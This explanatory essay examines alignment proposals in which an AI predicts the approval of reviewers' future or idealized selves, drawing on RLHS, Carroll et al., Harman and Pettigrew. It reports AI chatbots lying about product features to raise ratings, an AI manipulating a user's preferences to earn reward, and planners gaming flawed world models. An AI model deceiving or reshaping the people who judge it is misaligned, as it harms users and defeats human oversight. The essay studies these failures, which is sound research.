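# Simulating reviewers' future or idealized selves to evaluate proposed worlds

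## The proposal and its parts

AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. Most of its methods depend somewhere on a person judging whether what a system did, or is about to do, is good. That works as long as the person can tell. But a capable enough planner (an AI system that proposes a plan, together with the world the plan would lead to) could propose a way of living so unfamiliar that nobody could tell from a description whether it would be good. One family of proposals responds by having an AI model predict what the reviewers, the real people whose judgment should decide, would say if they were better placed to judge, perhaps because they had lived in the proposed world or had thought about it for a very long time. The predicted verdict then stands in for their approval.

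The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay on Arbital, that a person evaluating a whole future would have to judge worlds "as alien to us as we would be to the first farmers". He thought this would probably require people to learn more than humanity knows now, become radically different and wiser, and settle every open question about what kind of society we want.

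Part of the problem is that reviewers lack facts. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond. It searches for actions whose predicted camera footage looks good to people, but a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake can look as good as one that keeps it safe. They hope to get the prediction model to report what it "knows" about the diamond. A reply in the forum thread *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* adds that if the human overseers already know everything the model knows, ordinary training on human feedback is enough. This seems too optimistic for a new way of life, because a reviewer could have every fact about the proposed world and still not know what to make of it, just as a childless person can read everything about parenthood and remain unsure.

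### Planning, evaluation and execution

The proposals make most sense in a system that separates making plans, judging them, and carrying them out. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, argued for this arrangement over a single opaque agent that does everything. In what he calls an open agency, generative models produce many candidate plans, most of which are discarded. Separate critics compare the candidates, and agents with limited tasks and budgets carry out the plans that remain. Drexler notes that these are roles and that one large model could in principle fill all of them, so dividing the work this way does not by itself make the critic independent of the planner.

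To judge a plan, the system needs a world model, which predicts what would happen if someone carried out the plan. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the researcher davidad proposed learning the world model from scientific data and drawing the goals separately from human stakeholders, before any planning. The stakeholders would then get reports on the proposed policy and on where the world was heading without it, and would decide collectively, for example by a weighted vote, whether to deploy it. In 2024 he marked this draft as largely outdated by his later programme, Safeguarded AI, which he still counts as an open agency. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, go further and propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but does not act in it.

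*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) ranks world models by how far people can check them. A trained black-box simulator ranks near the bottom, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited ranks well above it. The paper acknowledges that people may not be able to write an accurate enough model by hand for AI systems that deal directly with human users or the world economy. The same surely applies to a model of how a whole population would live under new conditions, so anyone who tries to model this will probably be using something close to the black box.

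The quality of the world model matters a lot, as a small robotics experiment illustrates. In *Verify2Act* (2026), a model that handles both images and text proposes how to move some coloured blocks, a world model predicts where they will end up, a critic accepts or rejects the plan, and a robot executes it. Given the goal of putting the red block to the left of the blue one, the critic rejected the first plan because the world model did not predict that result, and accepted the second. With a different world model, the critic could not verify 38% of the plans within its allowed number of attempts, and the robot carried those out anyway. They succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the plans the critic had accepted. These rates are a rough measure, because the failures include sound plans that the robot executed badly. Still, when the predictions were poor, the critic's approval was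 almost no guide to whether a plan would succeed, even in a task where anyone can see whether the red block is on the left.

### Where approval enters

An approval signal is a score, or a yes or no, used to accept or reject a planner's proposals or to train the planner. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the first use with a short program. A policy proposes an action, a world model simulates it ten steps ahead, and a verifier estimates the risk. If the action breaks a hard rule, the program substitutes a safe one. If the verifier is uncertain, the program requests human approval. Otherwise the action goes ahead. This design is sensible for many purposes, but it sends the hardest cases to a person and assumes that the person can resolve them, which may not hold when the proposal is an alien way of life.

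In training, the best-known approval signal comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's outputs and say which they prefer. A reward model learns to predict these preferences, and developers then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The weakness is that people rate what they see at the time. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on how satisfied customers were at the end of the conversation, with a language model playing the customers. Satisfaction rose throughout training, while the value that customers got from their choices fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when neither did. *RLHS* proposes hindsight simulation, in which raters see a simulated outcome before they give a rating.

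Approval can also apply to individual steps. MONA, a training method that David Lindner explained on the podcast AXRP (2025), can give each step one reward for its results and another for how much sense humans think it makes in the long run. The results reward is often zero for an intermediate step, so the step's reward then comes mostly from the humans' opinion of where things are heading.

None of these schemes can have a real person review every plan. The 2026 post *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (IDA is a family of training methods that Christiano proposed in the 2010s) estimates that one person going about the day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, while useful AI labour would involve billions or trillions of evaluations. The plans would also be part of a world model that people cannot read. The system therefore needs a learned substitute for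 the reviewer, like the reward model already used in RLHF. Because the substitute predicts what people would say, its designers can choose which people it predicts and in what circumstances.

### The proposal in four steps

1. Pick the reviewers. The set of people, or other beings, whose views are the starting point is the extrapolation base.
2. State the conditions under which to imagine them, such as ten years of residence in the proposed world, or a century of study free of factual mistakes.
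3. Simulate them. An AI model, the simulator, predicts what each reviewer would say of the proposed world under those conditions.
4. Use the verdict. The predicted score becomes the approval signal, either to train the planner or to decide whether a plan goes ahead.

Much of the difficulty lies in the first two steps. In Christiano's version, an agent picks the action *a* that maximizes *V*(*a*), the extent to which its human operator would consider the action good "upon reflection". He says in the same Arbital essay that defining *V* formally requires defining both the operator and reflection. He regards defining reflection as a tricky philosophical problem, because nobody has a settled way to start from a person as they are and work out what they would do if they made no mistakes.

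The two main kinds of conditions in step 2 produce different kinds of verdict. A hindsight verdict is what a reviewer would say of a world after living in it for a stated time. A reflective verdict is what a reviewer would say after becoming better informed and thinking for a long time, without having to live there. The idealization procedure is the list of changes that turns the real reviewer into the reflective one (more information, more time, fewer errors). The best-known proposal of the reflective kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer.

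Hindsight and reflective verdicts are predictions, whereas a person's answer today can be observed directly, and asking again next week would show whether it had changed. A hindsight verdict can be checked if somebody builds the world and waits, though by then the decision is long past. A reflective verdict may never be checkable, since nobody can think for a thousand years. Christiano saw this problem too. A system that learns from examples of reflection needs people to do the reflecting, which in practice means something like a week with AI assistants, and he called it a big open question whether that would leave anyone well enough informed.

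He also doubted that anyone should score worlds. *Indirect decision theory*, also on Arbital, first defines the utility of a world *w* as how good he would judge *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection, which is almost exactly a reflective verdict. It then suggests scoring actions instead, because judging an action well enough to guide an AI requires only as much wisdom as the AI has. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. To reward the right choice, the overseer needs to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given what the AI knows, not where the diamond really is.

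This reduces how much the overseer has to understand for most decisions. It helps less when the action is "move a million people into a new way of life", because whether that action is good depends mostly on what the life is like. Christiano could correctly reply that the overseer still needs to understand the new life only as well as the AI does. But an AI that could design such a life might understand it rather well, and the overseer would then have to as well.

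### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are made up. A planner proposes a city whose residents share memories directly. A woman who lives there can recall her neighbour's wedding, or his worst week at work, as vividly as her own. Ana, one of the reviewers, reads a full and honest description of the city and scores it 30 out of 100. A simulation of Ana after ten years in the city gives it 85. A simulation of Ana after long reflection, in which she learns all she can about the city but never moves there, gives it 55. If plans need 50 points to go ahead, the city fails on Ana's own score but passes on either simulation's score.

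One advantage of the 30 is that Ana actually said it, and hers is one of the lives at stake. Relying on her current judgment also offers some protection against manipulation. The post for IDA skeptics, drawing on the researcher Abram Demski, points out that an agent which aims at a human's later evaluation has a reason to manipulate or deceive that human. If the current Ana does the scoring, a plan to brainwash her gets a low score and is rejected. The same post acknowledges that the current human cannot assess a plan built on concepts she does not have. Ana has never had anybody else's memory, so her 30 might be a considered objection to the loss of privacy, or it might only reflect how strange the city sounds to her.

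If the simulation is accurate, the person who gives the score of 85 knows what she is judging. But by then the city has had ten years to influence her, and much of what she remembers happened to other people. Residents would also give a high score to a city that had quietly removed their ability to want anything else.

That worry doesn't apply to the 55, since the reflective Ana never lived there. But the 55 depends heavily on the idealization procedure. Somebody decided what she would read, who would argue with her and when she would stop, and different choices might have produced 40 or 70.

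One can also refuse all three. The reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* argues that AI should give people the time and safety to work out what they value, and keep options open meanwhile. It says that every proposal seen so far for AI to replace normal moral deliberation seemed "really bad to me". On that view, the city should stay unbuilt while Ana thinks over her 30, with an AI's help if she wants it. This is attractive when waiting does little harm. But the decision rests on her 30 in the meantime, so if she is wrong about the city, people go without something good for as long as she takes.

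Choosing between the 85 and the 55 also assumes that the numbers are informative, and so far the only reason to think so is that a model produced them. Whether the real Ana would say anything close to 85 after ten real years is a question of fidelity, meaning how closely a simulated person matches the real one under the same conditions. Answering it requires evidence about how well AI can predict people, and especially how well it can predict them changing their minds.

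Even a perfectly accurate simulation would not settle whose judgment counts. Someone still has to say which of the three Anas to listen to, and why to listen to Ana rather than her neighbour, her children, or people who would never move to the city but would have to live next to it.

The proposal also depends on trust in the simulator. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) argues that a model which only scripts the consequences of an action does not have to be aligned, since it infers states and makes no decisions. That defence is much weaker here, because the simulator's verdict determines whether the city goes ahead. If the planner and the simulator are the same model, which Drexler's division of roles allows, then the same system is both seeking approval for the city and reporting that Ana would love it.

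## The verdict of someone who has lived in the proposed world

Ana's score of 85 for the memory-sharing city, given after ten years there, is a hindsight verdict. But "after ten years there" leaves many details open, and the simulator could return quite different scores depending on how its designers fill them in.

Designers have to decide who answers. Some of the people who moved to the city would leave within a year, so designers who simulate only an Ana with ten years of residence miss the verdict of an Ana who left. Children born in the city would judge it differently, because they never chose it and know nothing else. The length of the stay matters too. After a month Ana is mostly reporting on novelty or homesickness, and after forty years she may barely remember living any other way. This city makes the comparison with her old life even harder, because after ten years of recalling other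 people's weddings she may no longer have a clear sense of what it was like to have a mind to herself.

The score also depends on what Ana compares the city with. An 85 might mean that the city is better than her old life, the life she would have had by now if she had stayed, or other cities the planner could have proposed. The wording of the question matters too, since Ana could be glad she moved and still advise someone like her former self not to.

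A reasonably complete version would use the score Ana would give the city ten years after moving there, with her memories of her old life intact. It would average her scores over simulated runs, including those where she left early, and compare the result with how her life would have gone if she had not moved.

### The argument from experience

The argument for listening to residents is short:

1. Residents know what life in the proposed world is like, and outsiders do not.
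2. Better informed judgments are more reliable than worse informed ones.
3. So residents' verdicts should decide whether a plan goes ahead.

The first premise is mostly true. Philosophers call an experience transformative if nobody can imagine having it until they have had it. Elizabeth Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, doubts that pregnancy and parenthood are like this, but argues that even if they are, a woman can still decide rationally by relying on the testimony of people who have been through them. A hindsight verdict is a sort of manufactured testimony, and an accurate one could help Ana in the same way. Harman also discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they will be thinking of how glad they are that their children exist. Residents of the city could be unreliable for a similar reason if they have made friends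 there they would otherwise never have met. They might also know the city's daily life well but know little about who pays for it.

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, calls the idea behind the second premise an "epistemic intuition" that informed motivations improve on uninformed ones. This intuition is hard to dispute when the information consists of plain facts. If Ana gave the city 30 because she thought residents couldn't keep anything private, and it turns out they can, she should raise her score.

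However, the conclusion follows only if information is the sole difference between the resident Ana and the present one. Ten years in the city would also give her new friends, habits and wants. Some of the rise from 30 to 85 may come from what she learned and the rest from these other changes, and nobody can tell from the number how much comes from each. Harman describes an extreme case in which a drug would lead someone to make terrible choices but leave them delighted to have taken it. Anyone who knew this beforehand would ignore the delight, much as they might ignore the contentment of someone in an experience machine, which feeds people pleasant illusions.

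### Being glad afterwards

The drug is easy to dismiss because the gladness it produces is unreasonable. But Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argued that later gladness can be reasonable and still give people no reason to act beforehand. Her main case is a couple deciding whether to give their deaf baby, Stevie, a cochlear implant. If they decline, Stevie will very likely grow up to be a happy deaf adult, with strengths, interests and friendships shaped by his deafness. His parents will love him as he is and will not wish that he had become someone utterly different. They can predict all of this, but on Harman's view their predicted gladness gives them no reason to decline the implant.

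Harman thinks not. The reasoning relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. If you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer something, and that you will be no worse placed then to know or evaluate things, you should prefer it now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because the standard for a belief is always truth, and a future self who knows at least as much as you do is a kind of expert. Preferences have no such fixed standard. Once Stevie has grown up, his parents reasonably prefer that he is deaf because they love the person he has become. While he is a baby, they do not yet love that adult, so they lack that reason. Their reasonable preferences can change without their learning anything in the intervening years, because they come to love the adult Stevie.

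She also claims that the parents should choose the implant. She acknowledges that this is controversial, and some deaf advocates firmly reject it. To defeat the principle, she needs only the weaker claim that the parents are not obliged to prefer leaving the baby deaf. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace, quoted in Bioethics Today's *The Impossibility of Regret*, also sees no inconsistency in being glad of one's own disability while choosing for one's children not to have it.

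Harman's other case is less contentious. A fourteen-year-old who has a baby now will love the child and be glad she had it, even if she later admits that things would have gone better if she had waited. Hardly anyone thinks that later gladness is a good reason for a fourteen-year-old to get pregnant. If she waits, she will love the child she has in her twenties and be glad she had that child instead.

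Choosing whichever option would leave a person gladder doesn't help. Harman imagines Mary, who is just about managing with four children. A fifth would leave her and the children considerably worse off, but she would be more intensely glad of having the fifth child than of having sensibly stopped at four, because love stirs stronger feelings than prudence. Bykvist considers the reverse problem in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, where someone will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't, so she will wish she had chosen differently either way.

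This suggests that a designer should simulate at least two Anas, one who moved to the city and one who stayed in her old town, and ask each of them ten years later to rate where she lives. If both answer 85, the designer has mainly learned that Ana settles in wherever she lives.

Harman still thinks hindsight can be a good guide. She thinks she reasons well when she stays in to work on a paper, instead of going to a film, because she will be glad of it tomorrow. Working is the better choice in that case, which explains both why she will be glad and why she should do it. Later gladness is normally good evidence, but it can be defeated if the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, comes from attachment to someone, or comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Ana's 85 seems vulnerable on the last two counts. She has friends in the city,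 and because she got many of her memories from her neighbours, she may struggle to identify with an Ana who has only her own. Neither problem would matter much if the planner had only proposed shorter commutes. So hindsight verdicts are probably most trustworthy for modest changes, which present-day reviewers can already judge fairly well by themselves.

*Sour Grapes* (Jon Elster, 1983) describes a less flattering way to become content. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour, and people similarly lower their opinion of options they cannot have. Elster called the results adaptive preferences and distinguished them from wants that people reshape deliberately, since the fox does not notice his preferences changing. Harman distinguishes her deaf adult from the fox because the adult is making no mistake in preferring his life. But residents who cannot leave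 the city might well be lowering their opinion of life elsewhere, as the fox does with the grapes.

Elster also suggested a way to tell adaptation from learning. When their circumstances change back, people who have learned something tend to keep their new preference, while people who merely adapted tend to revert. A simulator could easily run this test by moving Ana back to her old town for five years and asking her to score the city again. If her score falls from 85 to 35, she had probably just got used to the city. A score that stays at 85 is harder to interpret, because she might have learned something there or living there might have changed her permanently.

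### Sharing the decision among selves

One reply is that both the earlier Ana and the later one could count. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats a person facing such a decision as a collective of past, present and future selves who value different things. He wrote the book after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. On his account, the decider should use her present beliefs about what is likely to happen, but score the possible outcomes with a weighted average of all her selves' utilities. A University of Bristol description of the project compares this to combining the judgments of many climate scientists into one figure for future sea level.

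Suppose that Ana at twenty, a very private person, would have given the city 20. The present Ana gives it 30 and the Ana of ten years' residence gives it 85. With weights of 0.1 on the past, 0.6 on the present and 0.3 on the future, the city scores

0.1 × 20 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 85 = 45.5,

which is below the 50 points it needs. If the present and future weights change places, it scores

0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.6 × 85 = 62,

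and goes ahead. The answer depends on the weights, and Pettigrew accordingly spends much of the book on how to set them. One could argue for favouring the future Ana, because she has to live there, or the present Ana, because she is the one deciding. The average also assumes that a point means the same to each of them, which is far from obvious if they care about different things.

Pettigrew later applied the idea to nudges, which steer people towards one option through small changes in how a choice is presented. A common test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected in 2019 that the test often gives the wrong answer when the nudge changes what people value, since they may approve of it only because their values changed. Pettigrew tries to base a better test on his weighted averages.

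Averaging weakens the influence of a resident whom the city has altered but does not remove it. If the planner could shape the residents until they gave the city 100, the first set of weights would yield exactly 50, and the city would pass.

### Judges who have lived more than one life

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both and accepting what all or almost all of them prefer. He added that people who know both and settle for the lower one have often lost the capacity to enjoy the higher, which let him discount their preferences. By this standard, a competent judge of the city would have lived both there and in an ordinary town, and would still be able to appreciate each. The Ana who has lived in the city for ten years has experienced both, but she now knows the ordinary town only from memory.

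David Sobel doubted that anyone could meet this standard for all the lives open to them. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he criticized the view that what is good for a person is whatever she would want for herself if fully informed, calling it "unworkable". A judge who has not lived the various lives lacks first-hand knowledge of them. As gwern's forum post *Against utilitarianism* presents the argument, a judge who does live them must either remember the earlier lives as she goes or forget them.

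In the serial version, Ana lives one life after another and remembers them all, but her memories change how she experiences each new life. If she arrives in the city after forty other lives, she will not be startled by what startles a newcomer. She learns what the city is like for someone who remembers forty lives, rather than what it would be like for Ana without them, which was the original question.

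In the amnesia version, Ana forgets each life before she starts the next and gets the memories back at the end. Each life can then go as it would have gone for an ordinary person. But her verdicts from inside different lives may contradict each other, and somebody has to reconcile them. The woman who suddenly remembers forty lives is also not much like any of the people who lived them. AI might make this version fairly easy to set up by running separate copies of Ana in separate worlds, but there would still be no judge to compare their reports.

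Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, makes a similar point by considering choices such as a religious or a secular life, or a life in the arts or in business. Whichever we choose, we become a different person and come to value some of what that life contains. The traits that let someone appreciate life as a monk may be the ones she would have to lose to enjoy life as a trader, so no single personality can appreciate every life as the person living it would. According to Kurt Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, Rosati also argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. A perfectly informed adviser might be so unlike Ana that Ana had no reason to care what the adviser wanted for her. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), adds that the human limits which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity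 to value".

There are decent replies to these objections. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* counts a person's ideals among her motivations, so the informed judge starts from Ana's own view of who she would like to be. gwern rejects the requirement that the judge never make mistakes, and most of Sobel's argument fails without that requirement. gwern also cites Stephen Campbell's thesis, which requires only that the ranking be accurate, not perfectly precise. People make similar rankings whenever they compare flavours of ice cream.

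An approval signal requires even less, since it only has to show whether the city is better than the town, not rank every possible life. But rough judgments are safe to use only if their errors fall in both directions. If judges tend to favour whichever life they are living at the time, their errors will all favour that life, and asking a thousand simulated Anas instead of one will not remove them.

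### Plans that change what people want

So far the city has changed Ana only as a side effect. A planner that gets its reward from her hindsight verdict also has an incentive to change her on purpose. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this formally. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which consists of states *s*, actions *a*, the probabilities of moving between states, and a fixed reward for each move. It then adds the person's cognitive state θ, which includes everything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function. The transition rule becomes *T*(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), so an action can change both the world and the person who judges it.

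In their simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to normal. Normal Bob scores each exposure at −100, and converted Bob scores it at +100. Suppose the AI exposes him three times in a row. The total is −300 by the standards he started with, 300 by the standards he ends with, and 100 if each exposure gets the score Bob would give it at the time (−100 + 100 + 100).

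The last of these, the hindsight verdict, gives the AI the most reason to manipulate him. The AI needs three exposures before it gains from converting Bob under moment-by-moment scores, but only one under hindsight scores. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche" for influence, because the earlier Bob's views no longer count. They think ordinary RLHF is similar, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Showing raters a simulated outcome first, as in *RLHS*, helps when they lack facts, but helps less when the outcome includes a change in what they want.

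Judging by the initial self's preferences can fail too. Derek, a character Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has always wanted to be a poet but would hate it. An AI that acts on his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though the later Derek would score every step at −10. The same AI will try to keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he is already one when they first interact. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives in all.

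| Objective | Whose judgment scores each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at that moment | Often pays the AI to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Ignores all the earlier selves |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Entrenches present views and can make later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts | The selves who would have existed without the AI | Gives up on AI helping people to improve their values |
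| Constrained real-time | The self at that moment, if the AI leaves natural change alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The self at that moment, looking one step ahead | Limits what the AI can do and still permits tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One self chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

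None of the eight objectives works in every case. Each either permits influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the AI can do very little. The examples are tiny, and they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would in practice. But the objectives fail even though the model assumes that the AI already knows what every possible Bob would want and how he would come to want it, so a perfect simulator would not solve the problem.

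People also can't tell from the scores alone which influence is bad, because the scores could stay the same if the conspiracy theories were replaced with music lessons that a reluctant child comes to love.

### Requiring both selves to agree

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the most direct safeguard. A plan passes only if every possible self expects at least as much reward from it as from the AI doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one that can't be made better for any self without becoming worse for another. A simpler version for Ana would require approval from just two selves, the present one and the one who has lived in the city.

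This rule stops the AI from converting Bob, because the normal Bob objects, and keeps Derek out of poetry, because the later Derek objects. But it also gives the present Ana a veto, even though the simulation was needed because she may not be able to judge the city. Her 30 is enough to block it, whatever the simulated resident thinks. The simulation can therefore lead to the rejection of a world that sounds appealing but that people would come to hate, but it can never get a good world approved when that world sounds strange to people now.

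The verdict also depends on how Ana rates doing nothing. If the present Ana gives her current life 25, the city's 30 beats it and she no longer objects, but if she gives it 60, she does. This seems reasonable, but it means that a planner could most easily win the agreement of people whose lives are already bad. The full rule is stricter, since one dissatisfied self among all those Ana might become can block a plan, even when doing nothing is also harmful. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, people may want to ask whether they should build the system at all.

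Another safeguard would let the present Ana judge how she would change as well as the result. She might accept arguments, visits, new friends and a trial year with the right to leave, but refuse drugs, deception or a ban on contact with outsiders. She might hesitate over a novel written specifically to convert her. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that some changes in our values come from outside forces and others from within, and that philosophers have hardly considered what such changes mean for autonomy. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model has no direct way to express preferences about being influenced, and suggest letting reward functions score the change from one reward function to another. Ana could then give a low score to "ten years of other people's memories made me like this" even if she had nothing against the life it led to.

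This safeguard permits more than a veto over the city itself would, but the present Ana must still judge things she hasn't experienced. Sharing memories is one of the ways the city would change her, and it is as unfamiliar to her as the city is. A long series of small changes, each acceptable to the Ana who has just been through the previous one, could also lead to a result the present Ana would have refused. If the present Ana must approve every step in advance, she can again veto the city.

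Harman's cases would also pass. Few ways of changing are more acceptable than coming to love one's own child, yet the fourteen-year-old's future love does not give her a reason to get pregnant. Similarly, Ana could agree to a trial year, make close friends in the city and be sincerely glad she went, without that gladness having been a reason to go.

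## Training AI on simulated hindsight

The closest existing experiment to training a planner on hindsight verdicts involves a shopping chatbot. Liang and colleagues developed Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) to address a problem with customer ratings. A customer who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation hasn't yet used what she is about to buy, so her rating is partly a guess about how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot can influence that guess, and raising her expectations is often easier than finding her a good product, but both improve her rating equally.

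Immediate reactions can mislead even when nobody deceives the customer. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small language model shopped for simulated users and learned from the attempts that seemed successful from the users' reactions. In three of five runs, its score on a daily exam fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered, while runs trained on the true results averaged 62 by the end. In those three runs, polite goodbyes were mistaken for success, so nearly everything the model learned came from failed attempts. One user, for example, wanted size 6.5 loafers for under $60, got nothing, thanked the agent warmly and left.

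### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues model a customer who talks to a chatbot and then acts on what she has heard. Her utility is the sum of the rewards she gets afterwards, with later rewards discounted:

*U* = Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; θ)

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, *a*ₜ is what she does, γ is the discount factor and θ stands for her preferences. After the conversation she has an internal state *z*, which includes whatever the chatbot has led her to believe. *EU*(*s*, *z*; θ) is the utility she can expect if the world is really in state *s* and she acts on *z*. There are then two ways to value the advice:

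- Foresight value: the average of *EU*(*s*, *z*; θ) when *s* follows *b*(*s* | *z*), the customer's own beliefs about the world.
- AI-expected hindsight value: the average of *EU*(*s*, *z*; θ) when *s* follows *P*(*s* | *w*), the beliefs of an AI world model whose internal state is *w*.

The two values differ only in whose beliefs about the world go into the average. The customer's state of mind *z* appears in both, because a customer who believes a lie will still act on it. The hindsight value penalizes the chatbot for what she does as a result.

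Suppose that a television lacks 8K resolution, which the customer needs. Buying it is worth −1 to her, buying one with 8K is worth 1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The chatbot says that it has 8K, and she becomes 90% sure that this is true. The foresight value of the lie is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. A world model that knows the television lacks 8K gives the lie a hindsight value of −1, because she buys the television. If the chatbot tells the truth, she buys nothing and both values are 0. So training on foresight value favours the lie, and training on hindsight value favours the truth. (The 90% is invented, but the payoffs are the ones used in the experiment.)

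### The training loop

The method goes through five steps:

1. The chatbot gives advice. It can see a table of three products, each with a price and eight features, but the customer has to ask about the features.
2. A language model playing the customer reasons in writing, then picks one of the products or none.
3. The world model simulates the outcome, for example whether the chosen television has the feature she needed.
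4. The simulated customer, now aware of the outcome, compares the service with that of a second store and says which was better.
5. Many such comparisons train the chatbot, either through a reward model (a method called PPO) or directly from the pairs of answers (DPO).

Liang and colleagues ran this for shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, with 10,000 training comparisons in each setting. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. The larger Llama-3.1-70B served as both the customer and the world model.

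On a scale from −1 to 1, a Llama-2-7B shopping chatbot trained with PPO on immediate ratings achieved a satisfaction score of 0.97 and a true utility of −0.71. When it was trained on simulated hindsight instead, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. Customers would have done much better buying nothing than following the first chatbot's advice, and slightly worse buying nothing than following the second's. Even a perfect chatbot would not have reached a true utility of 1, because some shops had no suitable product.

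Training on immediate ratings did less damage with DPO than with PPO, lowering true utility only to −0.51. This may be because PPO lets the chatbot keep trying new answers and find out which ones earn high ratings. If so, a more capable planner would probably exploit immediate ratings even more thoroughly.

Ordinary RLHF on shopping conversations also hurt performance outside shopping. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.50 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether models can spot made-up answers. After hindsight training, it was 0.58.

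### What real customers thought

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on hindsight. Each participant had a product requirement, asked the chatbot about it, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated the service out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could keep or return it. Finally, everyone gave a second rating.

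Customers' immediate ratings were almost the same, at 3.74 for the ordinary chatbot and 3.69 for the hindsight one. After they learned what they had bought, their ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for the ordinary chatbot and 0.43 for the hindsight one, and the regret rates were 0.64 and 0.23. So customers could not tell at the time which chatbot was serving them well.

The effect is large, but the study used only ten shopping scenarios with prepared replies. Despite its 200 participants, it therefore had effectively ten samples of each chatbot's behaviour, and the tiny *p*-values (4 × 10⁻⁸ for true utility) probably overstate the certainty. Hindsight was also about as easy as it could be, because the outcome arrived within minutes and was a plain fact about a product. The researchers told participants what to want, and nothing in the study gave them a reason to want something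 else afterwards.

In a similar test of the simulated customers, Llama-3.1-70B preferred the same store as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, and its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time. This supports using the model to judge shop assistants, but is only weak evidence that it could play a resident of an unfamiliar city.

Other researchers have since worked on making simulated users more realistic. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on logs of real conversations to produce private reactions and a rating at every turn. An assistant trained on these ratings did as well as one trained with a separate judge model, using less than half the compute. But the ratings still come during the conversation, so a realistic simulation of a deceived customer would presumably be as pleased with the chatbot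 as a real one.

Hindsight training has a weakness even in shopping tasks. In one example, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models have them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentions only the $950 model and calls it the only suitable option. The customer buys it, finds that the racks adjust, and never learns that she overpaid by $180. Liang and colleagues attribute this to partial hindsight, in which the customer learns only about the product she chose. Similarly, someone who has spent ten years in a proposed world knows how the city turned out but not what else the planner could have offered her.

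### When the AI predicts its own outcomes

More surprisingly, Liang and colleagues claim that the benefit remains even if the outcomes come from the AI's own world model, and they kept this claim in the version published in July 2026. They argue that the world model may be wrong about a television, but it will be equally wrong whatever the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot can't raise its score by distorting the prediction.

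The argument works only if the predicted result of a given purchase does not depend on the output being rated. The advice may change which television the customer buys, but it must not change what the world model predicts about a given television. If the world model is a language model, one suggested way to ensure this is to leave the conversation out of its prompt.

Simulating outcomes with the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, instead of the 70B model produced less accurate simulations, but true utility after PPO training was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 using the larger model and −0.71 using immediate ratings. This is decent evidence that the world model doesn't have to be very good for questions like whether a television has 8K resolution. The result doesn't cover models that deliberately slant their predictions.

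The condition fails if the output is a plan for Ana's city, because the world model needs the plan in its prompt to predict what life there will be like. The planner can then raise its score by finding plans for which the world model's predictions are too optimistic. Errors matter in the shop too. If the world model wrongly predicts that Option C has 8K, the chatbot will learn to recommend Option C. But the chatbot can only choose among three products it didn't design, while a planner could design an entire city around one of the world model's mistakes.

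A partial fix would be to show the world model the plan without the planner's arguments for it. This would stop the planner from winning approval through persuasive arguments, but it would not help if the city's own schools and newspapers promoted the plan.

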